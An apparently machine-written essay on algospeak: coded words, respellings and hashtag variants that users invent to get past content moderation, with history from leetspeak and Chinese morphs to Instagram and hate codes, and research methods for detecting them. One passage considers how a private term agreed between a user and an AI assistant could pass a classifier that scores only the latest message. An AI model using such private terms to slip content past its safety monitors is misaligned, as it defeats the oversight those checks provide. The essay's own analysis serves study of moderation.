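# Algospeak: coded vocabularies under content moderation, and what they show about private terms between users and AI assistants

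## Coded words, moderation rules and shared meaning

People on social media use the verb "unalive" in place of "kill" or "die", often to avoid mentioning suicide directly. Merriam-Webster's *unalive* (2025) lists the regular verb forms, plus an adjective, "unalived", meaning dead. Its examples include both serious and silly uses. In one, a person asks whether someone important has died, and in another, a person remembers that Grandma "almost unalived me" over forgotten bread. The word spread on video platforms such as TikTok, among users who feared that the platform would flag or remove videos containing the usual words.

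A reader who has never seen "unalive" can usually work out what it means, because "un-" and "alive" are ordinary English and the rest of the sentence narrows down the meaning. A keyword filter only compares the letters of a post with a list of banned strings, so it misses "unalive", which doesn't contain "kill", "die" or "suicide". *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) compares the first generation of such filters to a find-and-replace tool, good at exact matches and easy to defeat with small alterations. A moderator can add "unalive" to the list, but the filter will then also catch jokes and posts by people asking for help, and it will still miss whatever word people move to next.

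### What counts as algospeak

Algospeak is wording that people choose so that human readers will understand it but automated moderation is less likely to. The stock example is "unalive". The name blends "algorithm" with "-speak". Merriam-Webster's *algospeak* dates its online use to 2021, and The Quint's *Algospeak* traces the present sense to a tweet from December that year. Wilton (2025), in *algospeak*, an entry on a word-history site, found the name in a tweet from 13 May 2016, but that tweet is about "filter bubbles" and its writer may have meant something looser. The name became widely known through Lorenz's *Internet 'algospeak' is changing our language in real time* (2022), which the Washington Post published on 8 April. Someone added "algospeak" to Urban Dictionary the same day.

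Lorenz defined algospeak as code words and turns of phrase, which leaves out emoji and gestures. Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, interviewed 19 TikTok creators in the summer of 2022. Several had switched to emoji or gestures because they thought the platform could already read their altered words. One doubted that any moderation system would flag him for widening his eyes and nodding at the camera. Klug and colleagues therefore broadened the term to cover any text, image or sound that users adapt to algorithmic interference, which includes wording that hides nothing from anybody. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, keep this range of forms but require that the intended audience can still recover the meaning while fully automated moderation becomes less likely to detect it.

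Algospeak also differs from slang, polite euphemism and encryption in who is meant to understand it. Slang marks a group, and it works partly because some people outside the group don't follow it. Polite euphemisms are meant to be understood by everyone present. When a doctor tells a family that a patient "passed away", the soft wording is there to spare their feelings. Encryption excludes everybody without the key, but any computer with the key can read the message. Algospeak is meant to be understood by people, often as many as possible, but not by the moderation program. Fillies and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Herbert Clark's distinction between the addressees of an utterance, here the people, and the bystanders who overhear it, here the program.

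Algospeak's closest older relative is probably "Aesopian" language. The Conversation's *What is algospeak* recounts how the satirist Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin and others used this allegorical style to get round censorship in Tsarist Russia. Algospeak could start out much cruder than allegory because it had to get past programs that match letters, whereas a human censor could, in principle, understand everything the intended readers could.

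The same word can fall under different ones of these labels depending on how it is used. "Unalive" is algospeak in a caption about suicide prevention but just slang in a joke between friends, and Merriam-Webster classes it as a euphemism.

### From a written policy to a penalty

The bystander program's behavior depends on work that people do first. A platform writes a policy that says what content it does not allow. Palla and colleagues describe how the platform then turns this policy into something a machine can apply. Specialists write detailed guidelines, and annotators follow them to label a large set of example posts as allowed or forbidden. Engineers use the labelled posts to train a classifier, a program that scores new content for whether it breaks the policy, and they set the score at which the platform acts.

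Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses separate systems to score posts and act on them. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and enforcement software that deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to human reviewers. The reviewers' decisions then become further training data. Meta's *Detecting violations* reports over 15,000 reviewers working in more than 80 languages.

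A new word can slip through at each of these links, and the reasons differ.

An existing policy often covers a coded word already, provided the person applying it knows what the word means. A rule against promoting suicide, for example, also applies to posts that say "unalive". Rules about wording itself tend to cover the kinds of wording that the people who wrote them had already seen. YouTube clarified in June 2020 that a video loses some or all of its advertising if its title or thumbnail contains a swear word misspelled to disguise it (*Upcoming and recent ad guideline updates*). That rule covers a swapped letter, but it does not obviously cover "frog", which Klug and colleagues list as a stand-in for "fuck", because "frog" is not misspelled.

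The labelled examples can also be out of date. If annotators labelled them before a word took on its coded sense, the training data contain only innocent uses of the word, or none. Palla and colleagues point out that when platforms revise their guidelines, relabelling the old data to match is often impractical. An annotator who doesn't know the new sense will also mark a forbidden post as allowed, and the classifier is then trained on the mistake.

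The slowness of word lists is more deliberate. Under Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022), regional staff must collect and assess at least 50 pieces of content containing a word before policy teams decide whether to list it as a slur. Staff can propose additions at any time, and Meta audits the lists once a year. The 50-piece minimum is a sensible guard against banning harmless words, but it also means that a slur must already be in some circulation before it can be listed.

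Meta says its software is very good at finding the same content again but much worse at recognizing small differences in wording. For example, a person sees at once that changing two words makes a misleading health headline accurate, but the software may miss it. A classifier also tends to give a low score to a post built around an unfamiliar code word. If the post is forbidden, the system misses it (a false negative), and no human reviewer looks at it unless another user reports it. Even then, the reviewer may not know the word.

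The opposite error, a false positive, occurs when the system flags allowed text, and it also produces algospeak. Lorenz quotes a community manager who works with streamers on Twitch, a live video site. He says people there now say "saltines" when they mean actual crackers, because Twitch treats "cracker" as a slur.

Platforms can penalize content in several ways. Meta's *Taking action* lists removal, reduced distribution and warning labels, and Meta often reduces the reach of content that falls just short of the standard for removal. YouTube can restrict advertising income. The creators in the study by Klug and colleagues had lost videos, been temporarily blocked from uploading and, in a few cases, lost their accounts. Some also suspected shadowbanning, in which a platform hides a video without telling its maker.

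When penalties are hidden, creators have to guess which words trigger them. Lorenz describes shared documents in which TikTok creators list hundreds of words they believe the moderation systems penalize. A few of the interviewed creators thought some of these beliefs were mistaken, and one called algospeak possibly a "hyper-paranoid kind of language". The nineteen interviews, with people recruited because they already used algospeak, are good evidence of what users believe about moderation, but they can't settle what the software does. Users may well have invented some coded words to get around rules that don't exist.

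With a large language model, a platform can put the text of its policy into the model's instructions and ask for a judgement, without needing a labelled training set. That lets the platform change its criteria quickly, but *Policy-as-Prompt* and the more recent *Case as Judge* (2026) both warn that small changes in the policy's wording or layout can alter decisions about the same content. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) claims that the company's newer systems can follow rapidly changing code words, emoji meanings and slang. Meta supports this with figures on scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, but gives none on code words.

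### New spellings, new meanings and meanings that move again

It matters a good deal what kind of change a word has gone through, and discussions of algospeak often run the kinds together.

"Seggs" is a respelling of "sex". It still sounds like the original, so a newcomer can sound it out, and a program that allows for variant spellings may be able to recognize it.

"Accountant" for "sex worker" is a code word: an existing word, or an emoji, to which people have given a second meaning that others must learn. The letters offer no help. Worse for the moderator, most people who write "accountant" are presumably talking about accountants, so putting the word on a list would mostly produce false positives. Only the surrounding text, or knowledge of who is speaking, separates the two senses. ("Unalive" fits neither description very well. It doesn't alter the spelling of "kill", and it had no everyday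 job before this one. It is closer to a paraphrase squeezed into a single word.)

A code word can also change its meaning again after people have learned it. The best candidate is "cute winter boots", which began appearing in TikTok videos in January 2025. Wilton explains it as a coded reference to resistance to the new Trump administration, one that took advantage of the way TikTok's algorithm favours posts about products. A video of 23 January presented advice about First Amendment rights as safety tips for going out in one's boots. An Urban Dictionary entry of 24 January defined the same phrase as slang for guns. The dates are too close together to show that the second sense grew out of the first, but a moderator who had learned only the first would have misread a post that used the second.

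This sort of change is called drift, and it can happen without a moderation rule. "Preppy" once suggested upscale brands such as Ralph Lauren, but for many young people it now suggests the bright pink clothes that middle-school girls like. An interview in TimesLIVE's *How algorithms are transforming the way we communicate* (2025) attributes this partly to normal semantic drift, which TikTok shops accelerated by advertising under a trending word. Nobody was using the word to hide anything, so a shift in meaning alone is weak evidence that anyone is trying to get round a policy.

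### The euphemism treadmill and replacement under enforcement

Polite words can also stop sounding polite. "Toilet" once referred to a dressing table and to washing and dressing. People then used it as a polite name for the lavatory, but it took on the associations of the thing it named, and many people now find it blunt and say "bathroom" instead. The psychologist Steven Pinker called this cycle the euphemism treadmill.

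Algospeak resembles a faster euphemism treadmill, but people replace its words for a different reason. A euphemism wears out when listeners start to associate it with the unpleasant thing it names, whereas people abandon an algospeak word because a platform can now detect it, or because they believe it can. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Klug says that TikTok soon detects a respelling such as "B00BS" and that people then move to new codes, images or gestures. Lorenz likewise found users who believed that platforms had begun to flag "seggs". People can drop "seggs" without it having become embarrassing, and "sex" remains an ordinary word wherever the filter doesn't apply.

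If a moderation rule goes away, a word used only to avoid it should lose its purpose, whereas a euphemism should not. A recent change at YouTube comes close to testing this. In January 2026 YouTube made non-graphic, dramatised treatments of controversial issues eligible for advertising income, and Jamaica Gleaner's *YouTube relaxes monetisation policy on videos with controversial content* (2026) includes suicide and self-harm among those issues. If people say "unalive" only to protect their income, the word should become rarer on YouTube. It may persist, though. The writer Adam Aleksic argues in The New World's *Algospeak* that some young people may have learned "unalive" before "suicide", and some claim to feel more comfortable with it. Others find it goofy and think it belittles the subject. A word first adopted because of enforcement can evidently remain in use as a euphemism.

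### Terms that two partners share

Research on conversation has several terms for how people understand each other's words. Common ground is the knowledge that speakers share and know they share, so they can leave it unsaid. A convention is a way of saying something that works because the people involved expect each other to use it. "Unalive" is now a convention among a great many people who have never met. A conceptual pact is a temporary agreement between two partners about what to call something. If two flatmates spend an evening working on a broken boiler and start calling it "the patient", they understand each other, but a visitor who arrives late does not, though nobody meant to exclude the visitor. Fillies and colleagues apply common ground to algospeak and say that the more context a community shares, the further its wording can move from the plain form before its members stop understanding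 it.

Over a long conversation, a user and an AI assistant may settle on a private term, a word whose special meaning comes only from that user's conversations with that assistant, perhaps only to save time. A policy written in general language would cover that meaning, just as it covers the meaning of "unalive", but the person or system applying the policy has to know the meaning first.

Moderators do learn what public code words mean, though late. Staff can collect their 50 posts, other users file reports, and journalists and dictionaries publish definitions. A private term leaves none of these traces. But the assistant, unlike a moderation program, is being addressed, and the user may have defined the term a few hundred messages earlier in the conversation, which helps if the assistant still has access to that message. A separate classifier that scores only the latest message can't see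 the earlier definition, much like the visitor who has just heard about "the patient".

Dictionaries, interviews, news reports and the platforms' own documents cover fairly well how public code words get ahead of public rules. There is little direct evidence about what happens to a term that only one user and one assistant share, so any answer has to rely partly on analogy.

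## Banned keywords and their replacements, from bulletin boards to Instagram (1980s to 2016)

### Word lists and leetspeak

People respelled words on computers long before social media. In the 1980s, home-computer owners dialled into bulletin boards, small systems for messages and files that a hobbyist might run on a spare phone line. Some users began replacing letters with digits and symbols, so "elite" became "leet" and then "1337". This style, leetspeak, showed that the writer belonged to a board's inner circle. By a common account, it also got words like "hacker" past operators who filtered out forbidden topics, though it is hard to establish now which purpose came first.

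People can read "3" as "e" because it looks like a backwards E and the rest of the word helps, but a filter that only compares characters treats the two as different.

A filter can convert every "3" to "e" before checking a word against the banned list, but this works only for substitutions that somebody has thought of. Using only the 26 letters of the alphabet, an eight-letter word with no double letters has 434 respellings that differ from it by one added, dropped or changed letter, and tens of thousands that differ by two. A programmer can avoid listing them by having the filter flag near matches, but a filter that flags everything within one letter of "sex" also stops "six", "set" and "sea".

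Even exact matching blocks innocent words. In 1996 the internet provider AOL stopped residents of Scunthorpe, England, from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscenity. Programmers still call this the Scunthorpe problem. A filter that matched only whole words would allow "Scunthorpe", but it would miss the obscenity whenever somebody ran it together with the next word. An operator can choose which kind of mistake to make more often, but can't avoid both with a filter that checks only letters.

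### Harmony, river crab, aquatic product

Chinese internet users faced lists of banned words on a far larger scale, and the forbidden topics were often political. The state holds internet companies responsible for what their users post, so the companies keep lists of sensitive terms and block or delete posts that contain them. Many Chinese words sound the same or nearly the same but are written with different characters, so a writer can replace every character in a banned word and readers can still recognize it by sound.

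The best-known chain of replacements began in the mid-2000s, when Hu Jintao's government made a "harmonious society" an official goal. Chinese internet users started to say, sarcastically, that a deleted post had been "harmonized". When sites began to filter "harmony" (*héxié*) too, people wrote "river crab" (*héxiè*), which differs in speech only in the tone of the second syllable. Some later switched to "aquatic product", a trade category that includes river crabs.

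The first step in this chain depends on sound and the second on meaning, so "aquatic product" shares no sound or character with the banned word "harmony", and a program that compares the two finds no resemblance. A newcomer who sees the term without explanation has almost no chance of working it out. Someone who already knows about the river crab only has to make the small step from "river crab" to "aquatic product", and doesn't need to remember the slogan.

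The censor's costs also go up along the chain. River crab is a popular dish, and "aquatic product" is an everyday term in the food trade, so a site that bans these words will delete restaurant menus and fish prices along with the complaints. ("Harmony" was awkward enough to ban, given that the government kept using it.)

The companies don't publish their lists, so accounts of this chain rest on which posts vanished, which searches failed and what users wrote next. These observations are decent evidence that the words existed and of how people understood them, but weaker evidence that a ban prompted each change of term. "River crab" also stayed in use as a joke after "aquatic product" appeared.

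### Coded names for people

Chinese users also made up names for politicians and celebrities. Around 2013, a group of computer scientists, many of them at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, began to study these "morphs", or invented alternative names for people or events. Some users called the politician Zhou Yongkang "Instant Noodles", because his name shares the character *kang* with Master Kang, a famous noodle brand. Wen Jiabao, premier until 2013, became "Antenna". The Chinese title of the children's programme *Teletubbies* means roughly "antenna babies", and its word for "baby" contains the *bao* of his name.

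Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Be Appropriate and Funny*, took 548 morphs at random and sorted them by how people had formed them.

| How people formed the name | Share | Example | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar sound | 12.77% | "Silly Polite" (*Sha Ke Qi*) for Sarkozy (*Sa Ke Qi*) | How the real name sounds |
| Splitting a character | 0.73% | "Old Moon" for Hu Jintao | That the character for "Hu" consists of "old" and "moon" |
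| Nickname | 12.41% | "Old Jiang" for Jiang Zemin | How people usually address an older man |
| Translation | 3.28% | "Shrub" for Bush | What the English surname means |
| Meaning of a character | 20.26% | "Kim Sun" for Kim Il Sung | That a character in his name means "sun" |
| Historical parallel | 3.83% | "Conquer West King" for Bo Xilai | The career of a seventeenth-century general |
| Looks or other characteristics | 20.62% | "Kim Fat" for Kim Il Sung | What he looked like |
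| Reputation and public perception | 26.09% | "Staring at the Sea" for Barack Obama | The words on a piece of calligraphy he received in China |

The last three rows make up half the sample. Even a reader who knows the language well has to know something about the person to understand those names. About one name in eight is a respelling in the narrow sense, where the new name merely sounds like the old one.

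Zhang and colleagues also sorted the same 548 names by purpose. They attributed only 6.56 per cent to avoiding censorship, compared with 25.91 per cent to humour or vividness and 15.77 per cent to strong feeling or sarcasm. Another 25.32 per cent had mixed purposes, which may well include some evasion, so the real share is probably higher. Even so, a censor who deleted every odd name would mostly remove names coined for other reasons.

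The jokes help the names spread, which Zhang and colleagues argue is much of their purpose. Unlike a cipher, a morph has no secret key, and the person who coins it usually hopes that thousands of strangers will adopt it. It gives protection only because the censor has to decide quickly whether to block a post, without time to compile a codebook and look the name up.

Regular users, like machines, sometimes fail to understand algospeak. Nine native speakers who regularly used Chinese social media tried to identify the people behind 187 morphs, or coded names, that users had invented for 55 people. They scored 76 per cent on average, with half marks when they were unsure, and only 64 of the names were understood by all nine. They averaged 94 per cent on nicknames but 66 per cent on historical parallels. They failed when a name was very new or a poor description, or when they hadn't followed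 the news about its target. The panel was small and its members agreed only slightly in their ratings, so the differences between kinds of name are suggestive at best.

### Tracing a coded name back to a person

Huang and colleagues (2013), in *Resolving Entity Morphs in Censored Data*, made the first attempt to write a program that could identify whom a morph referred to. They assumed the morphs had already been found, and used timing to narrow down the possible targets. Mentions of a coded name and a real name should rise and fall together if they refer to the same person, because both follow the news. The program then ranked the remaining candidates by how well they matched the morph. Resemblance between the two names was an inadequate guide, because a morph such as "Instant Noodles" doesn't resemble the name it replaces.

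This program gave each morph a single answer for the whole collection of posts, which causes errors when a name's meaning depends on the post. "Conquer West King" means the general Wu Sangui in a post about history, but it means Bo Xilai in a post about Chongqing, the city Bo ran until his fall in 2012.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Context-aware Entity Morph Decoding*, therefore built a system that assesses each occurrence separately and finds the morphs automatically. Only 450 of the 19,704 distinct terms in a sample of nearly 4,700 posts from Weibo, the Chinese microblogging site, were morphs. A standard method for finding names in text scored just 6 per cent on the F-score, which is high only if a program finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

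The system first lists suspicious terms. These include nouns that rarely appear in news text, nouns that sound exactly like a known name but are written with different characters, and terms that begin with a common surname followed by characters rarely used in given names.

Next, it decides whether each occurrence of a suspicious term is really a morph. It links two occurrences if the posts have a social connection, for instance because one replies to or reposts the other, or if the same term appears among similar words. Each occurrence $i$ then gets a score $y_i$ between 0 (ordinary use) and 1 (morph), and the program chooses the scores that make this quantity as small as possible:

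$$Q = \mu \sum_{i=1}^{l} (y_i - y_i^0)^2 + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,(y_i - y_j)^2$$

The first sum covers the $l$ hand-labelled occurrences and grows when a score moves away from the human label $y_i^0$. The second grows when two occurrences with a strong link $W_{ij}$ get different scores. The constant $\mu$ sets the weight of the human labels relative to the links. A few human labels can then spread through the network to posts that nobody has checked. This is useful because 49 per cent of the morph mentions in the labelled posts appeared alongside another morph.

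Finally, the program looks for the person. It represents each term as a list of numbers learned from the words around it, so that terms used in similar surroundings get similar numbers. "Conquer West King" and "Bo Xilai" both appear near "Chongqing" and "fall from power", so they get similar numbers although the names look nothing alike. One version of the program learned from links in Wikipedia, where "Conquer West King" almost always means the old general. A classifier has much the same problem when its training examples predate a word's coded sense. A second version learned directly from social media posts.

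Zhang and colleagues report a significant improvement over the 2013 program without using a prepared list of morphs and their targets. But their program can place "Conquer West King" near Bo Xilai only because many people wrote about both in similar terms. It would have almost nothing to compare for a name that one person used twice.

### Eating-disorder hashtags on Instagram

In early 2012, journalists began to criticize social media companies for hosting posts that encouraged eating disorders. By May, Instagram, Tumblr and Pinterest had all announced restrictions. *Beyond the hashtag* (Gerrard, 2018) explains why the companies concentrated on hashtags, the words after a "#" that group posts by people who may not know each other. Software was bad at judging pictures. As late as 2015, the photo site Flickr's automatic tagger labelled images of the Dachau concentration camp "jungle gym". A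 hashtag is a label that the user has already supplied, and it helps a human moderator who has only seconds to decide.

Instagram stopped returning results for some tags and put a warning in front of others. This was close to a natural experiment, because users had a clear reason to change particular words, starting on a known date.

*#thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, covering the months before the restrictions and the years after. For 17 tags that Instagram had moderated, it found an average of about 40 altered spellings each. The paper's title is one of these, a variant of "thighgap", a term for a visible space between the thighs that some users treat as a mark of thinness.

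Edit distance, a standard measure of how much a spelling has changed, is the smallest number of single-letter edits needed to turn one word into another. "Thyghgapp" is two edits from "thighgap", with one letter changed and one added, and is still easy to read. Chancellor and colleagues found that the variants became more complex over time, so users kept changing their spellings rather than settling on one.

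Participation in pro-eating-disorder content, and support for it, were also 15 to 30 per cent higher among the groups that formed around the variants. According to Georgia Tech's press release about the study, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), posts under the variants mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders.

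The data don't support the claim, in the full headline of that release, that banning words "makes it worse". They do show that moderation failed to end the activity, that altered versions of the restricted tags multiplied, and that the people who gathered around those versions were, on average, in a worse state than the wider community. But this could have happened without the restrictions making anyone worse, if casual users gave up when their usual tag stopped working and the most committed ones learned a new spelling. The remaining group would then be more active and more distressed than the old one, even if no member had changed.

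To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same users from before the restrictions to after them, or compare the moderated tags with similar ones that Instagram had left alone. Instagram also grew quickly in these years, and more posts mean more variants, including typing errors. The figures for the variant groups don't measure how many people stopped seeing this material because their searches came back empty, which is the most important number to know before calling the policy a failure.

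As a milder alternative to a ban, Chancellor proposed that Instagram let people search for the tags but show them links to organizations that help, or suggest recovery-related terms in the search box. These ideas seem sensible, though the study gives no direct evidence that they would work better than a ban.

### Users who posted without hashtags

Chancellor and colleagues searched for posts by tag, so they counted only tagged posts. Gerrard opened new accounts and looked for ways to reach posts without a hashtag search, to see what such a method leaves out.

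Instagram restricted searches for certain tags, but at the time it still returned accounts with the same words in their names or profile descriptions. Gerrard found 96 accounts this way, 74 of them public. On Tumblr, she followed topics related to eating disorders and kept 50 of the blogs the site recommended.

| Platform | Accounts with coded posts | Posts | Posts with a hashtag |
|---|---|---|---|
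| Instagram | 74 | 1,612 | 561 (35%) |
| Tumblr | 50 | 1,000 | 218 (22%) |
| Both | 124 | 2,612 | 779 (30%) |

Gerrard suggests that users avoided hashtags because they knew that platforms were watching them. This is plausible, and some of the users whose profiles she read were aware of moderation, as they mention back-up accounts or the loss of an earlier one. But the counts can't confirm her explanation, because they were taken at one point in time and include no figures for the same users before 2012 or for people who post about other topics, many of whom may never use hashtags either. The study does show that a hashtag filter would have missed most of this material, whatever the users' reasons.

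Gerrard also shows how members recognized each other without tags. Many listed weights in their profiles using abbreviations that are just as common on fitness and nutrition accounts. Only the numbers set the two kinds of profile apart, and a moderator would need to work out what a number meant for that person's health to see the difference. Other users wrote that they were "not pro-anything", which Gerrard reads partly as reassurance aimed at moderators. A keyword filter can catch little of this, because there is no unusual word to block. Gerrard needed a long time to learn the signals, and warns that she may have misread some.

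Meanwhile the platforms' own recommendation systems undermined their moderation by showing users more of this material without their having to search for it or know a code word. Gerrard posted nothing and liked nobody's posts, yet Pinterest soon emailed her similar material almost daily. When she followed the topic "bulimia" on Tumblr, the site displayed a notice offering support and, underneath it, an automatic message that "all the best things about bulimia" would now appear on her dashboard.

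Gerrard nonetheless thinks that the hashtag restrictions were mostly successful at closing off the searches they covered. She suspects that they were meant for people who are curious but not yet involved, and who would start with an obvious search term. The restrictions also let a company show its critics that it was doing something. By the first of these standards a short list of well-known words might do fairly well, even if it hardly affects established members. (Gerrard is also wary of treating those members simply as a problem to remove, since the same accounts often mix harmful material with mutual support and talk of recovery.)

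### Why a longer list did not catch up

A moderator who adds each newly discovered word to a blocklist is relying on users to run out of alternatives. On Instagram, users came up with several hundred spellings of 17 restricted tags within about three years. Each spelling took only a few keystrokes to invent, but the moderator had to find and check it before blocking it.

Better matching can narrow that gap for respellings, because a program that counts edits can still match "thyghgapp" to "thighgap". It can't help with "river crab", which, like "accountant", is an ordinary term in its usual spelling. The morph programs got further because they used the words around a name, and later researchers took the same approach to hate speech and drug slang.

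## Ordinary words as hate and drug codes, and the first tools to find them (2016 to 2023)

### Company names as slurs

In September 2016, racist users on Twitter began to write "Google" for Black people and "Skype" for Jews, in a campaign they called Operation Google. Google had just announced software for detecting abusive comments, and they chose its name partly because the company could hardly ban it. *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* (Magu, Joshi and Luo, 2017) lists four more code words, among them "Yahoo" for Mexicans and "Skittle", the name of a sweet, for Muslims.

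A word list works no better here than it did for "accountant", because most people who write "Skype" presumably mean video calls. If one in a hundred posts containing the word were hateful, banning it would delete 99 harmless posts for every hateful one.

Keyword lists flag the wrong posts even when the listed words are rude in themselves. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2017 in which keyword matching produced false-positive rates as high as 76 per cent, because the keywords also caught posts that were offensive but not hateful.

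Franzese and colleagues use the term "polysemy retention" for a word that gains a hateful sense and keeps its old one. "Snowflake" still means a piece of frozen water, and "ratchet" is still the name of a tool as well as a misogynistic insult. To collect such words, they started with 21,263 entries from existing lists of abusive terms. They kept only words that had both a neutral and a derogatory sense in the dictionary, and that appeared both in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 onwards. After further filtering, 19 words remained. The newspaper requirement excluded "Skype", because the company didn't exist in 1964.

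Magu and colleagues tried to separate the two uses by looking at the rest of the tweet. They collected tweets containing the code words over about a month in autumn 2016 and labelled 1,999 of them by hand, 1,048 as hateful and 951 as not. They then trained a simple classifier that weighted the common words in each tweet and ignored their order. "#altright", "gas" and the triple parentheses that antisemitic users put around Jewish names were among the words and symbols that tended to accompany the hateful sense. The classifier got 79.4 per cent of the tweets right.

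That score comes from a sample that was about half hateful by design. The classifier caught 83 per cent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 25 per cent of the harmless ones. If only one in a hundred of 10,000 tweets were hateful, it would flag about 83 hateful tweets and nearly 2,500 harmless ones, so about 97 per cent of the flagged tweets would be harmless. This is still better than banning the word, but a moderator would not want to delete posts on that basis.

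Some of the harmless tweets did use the words in their coded sense. One user told a racist account that people now knew what "googles" and "skypes" meant and that the account wouldn't last. Magu and colleagues reasonably labelled this tweet as not hateful, but a program that had learned only to recognize the code would flag it.

### The boogaloo and its other names

The "boogaloo" movement in the United States changed its own name, whereas Operation Google had replaced the names of the people under attack. The word comes from the 1984 dance film *Breakin' 2: Electric Boogaloo*, whose title became a stock joke about sequels. By 2019, some gun-rights and anti-government groups were using "boogaloo" to mean a second American civil war, which they expected or hoped for.

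As platforms began to restrict the term "boogaloo" in 2020, members of the movement also wrote "boog", "big igloo" and "big luau". The last two sound roughly like "boogaloo", as "river crab" sounds like "harmony" in Chinese. A luau is a Hawaiian party, so members wore Hawaiian shirts to protests. They also put igloos on their flags and patches, where text filters can't detect them.

On 30 June 2020 Facebook banned a network of boogaloo accounts and groups that it considered violent. Several alternative names for the movement were already in circulation that spring, and people also enjoyed them as jokes, so the names were not simply a response to successive bans. The episode shows that a movement can have several names in use at once within a few months. When a moderator blocks one, members can switch to another they already know.

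### Finding code words with word vectors

Researchers wanted programs that could find such words without being told what they were. Most early attempts used word vectors, the lists of numbers that the 2015 morph program learned from the words around each name. A program can compare two words $u$ and $v$ by the angle between their vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

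The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, and lower when the words appear in different contexts. A moderator can start with "heroin" and look up the words with the highest scores.

This works well for slang with only one meaning, such as "ammo" for bullets, but badly for code words, because the program learns a single vector for each spelling. In a simplified example, each vector has two numbers, one for drug-related neighbours and one for kitchen-related neighbours. "Heroin" is (3, 1), and so is "ice" when it means methamphetamine, but "ice" meaning frozen water is (1, 4). If one use in ten refers to the drug, the combined vector for "ice" is roughly (1.2, 3.7). Its similarity to "heroin" is 0.59, barely above the 0.54 for the frozen-water sense alone.

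One way around this is to compare how different communities use a word. On a forum where people sell drugs, most mentions of "ice" may refer to methamphetamine, while on Wikipedia almost none do. A program can learn one vector for "ice" from the forum and another from Wikipedia, and flag the word if the two differ a lot. The program has to learn both sets of vectors together or align them afterwards to make them comparable. CantReader, a system from 2018, works this way and also uses a third collection, from a general discussion site such as Reddit, to help exclude words that are merely informal.

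*Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media* (2017) instead trained its program on grammatical links between words, such as which adjective describes a noun, as well as on which words appear nearby. In its example, "Those foreign skypes should be deported," a reader who has never heard of Operation Google can tell that "skypes" must be people, because they are called foreign and are to be deported. Two words get similar vectors if one could replace the other in a sentence, so a company name that often appears where the name of an ethnic group would fit is suspicious.

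Both approaches compare overall patterns of use. They can flag "ice" as a possible code word, but a moderator can't tell from the vector whether a particular post is about drugs or drinks.

### Hiding a known word and asking what fits

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, started with sentences that contained a known drug name rather than with suspicious words. They hid the name and used a language model to predict what else could go there.

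The model was BERT, which Google trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides and released in 2018. Zhu and colleagues trained it further on about 1.27 million Reddit posts from forums about drugs and online drug markets. They also gave their program a list of 33 ordinary drug names, such as "heroin" and "marijuana", but no slang.

One of their example sentences mentions a "former heroin addict who I did drugs with". The program hides "heroin" and keeps the rest:

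> former ____ addict who I did drugs with

BERT then ranks the words that could fill the gap, and the program checks whether any of the 33 known drug names is in the top five. Here "heroin" or "cocaine" should be among them, so the sentence passes. "Why is it so hard to find ____?" would probably fail, because "jobs", "gold" and "him" fit just as well. The program discards such sentences because they would make almost any noun look like a term for a drug.

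For each sentence $m$ that passes, BERT gives every word $c$ in its vocabulary a probability $h_{c,m}$ of being the hidden word. The program adds these up over all the remaining sentences:

$$w_c = \sum_m h_{c,m}$$

Suppose BERT gives "dope" a probability of 0.06 in the addict sentence and "shampoo" close to zero (invented numbers). If "dope" gets 0.09 in the next sentence, its total is 0.15. Over many thousands of sentences, words that people use in place of drug names build up high totals, and "shampoo" does not. The program sorts the words by total and gives the list to a moderator.

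This avoids the difficulty with "ice", because the program analyzes only sentences that are already about drugs, so it never averages in sentences about frozen water.

Zhu and colleagues ran the same procedure on posts about weapons and sex. They measured precision, the share of the top-ranked words that were on a reference list of code words. For drugs, they used a list of slang compiled by the US Drug Enforcement Administration.

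| Method | Drugs: first 10 / first 100 | Weapons: first 10 / first 100 | Sex: first 10 / first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors alone | 10% / 9% | 30% / 18% | 10% / 9% |
| Word vectors, limited to words unusually common in the posts | 30% / 18% | 30% / 18% | 40% / 13% |
| Comparison between communities (CantReader) | 0% / 10% | 20% / 11% | 10% / 10% |
| Hidden words, keeping every sentence | 30% / 26% | 30% / 15% | 50% / 15% |
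| Hidden words, discarding vague sentences | 50% / 36% | 40% / 20% | 70% / 19% |

Five of the first ten suggestions for drugs were right, as were 36 of the first hundred. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because when the researchers checked ten of the supposed mistakes, they judged only five to be wrong. The others included real slang that the official list lacked. However, the table may understate CantReader's performance, because the researchers ran the competing methods themselves and could not reproduce the results its developers had reported.

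A second program guessed which drug each code word meant. For "weed", for example, it collected the sentences containing the word, discarded those that didn't seem to be about drugs, and guessed which drug name would fit in its place in each of the rest. "Marijuana" came up about 36,100 times and "ecstasy" 4,200 times, so the program chose marijuana. Across all the drug slang, its first choice was correct 20 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for guessing at random among 33 names. The right answer was among its top three choices 38 per cent of the time.

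These scores are out of date, because BERT is far smaller than the language models that platforms have since begun using to judge content against a written policy. But the method's limits come more from the evidence it uses than from the size of the model.

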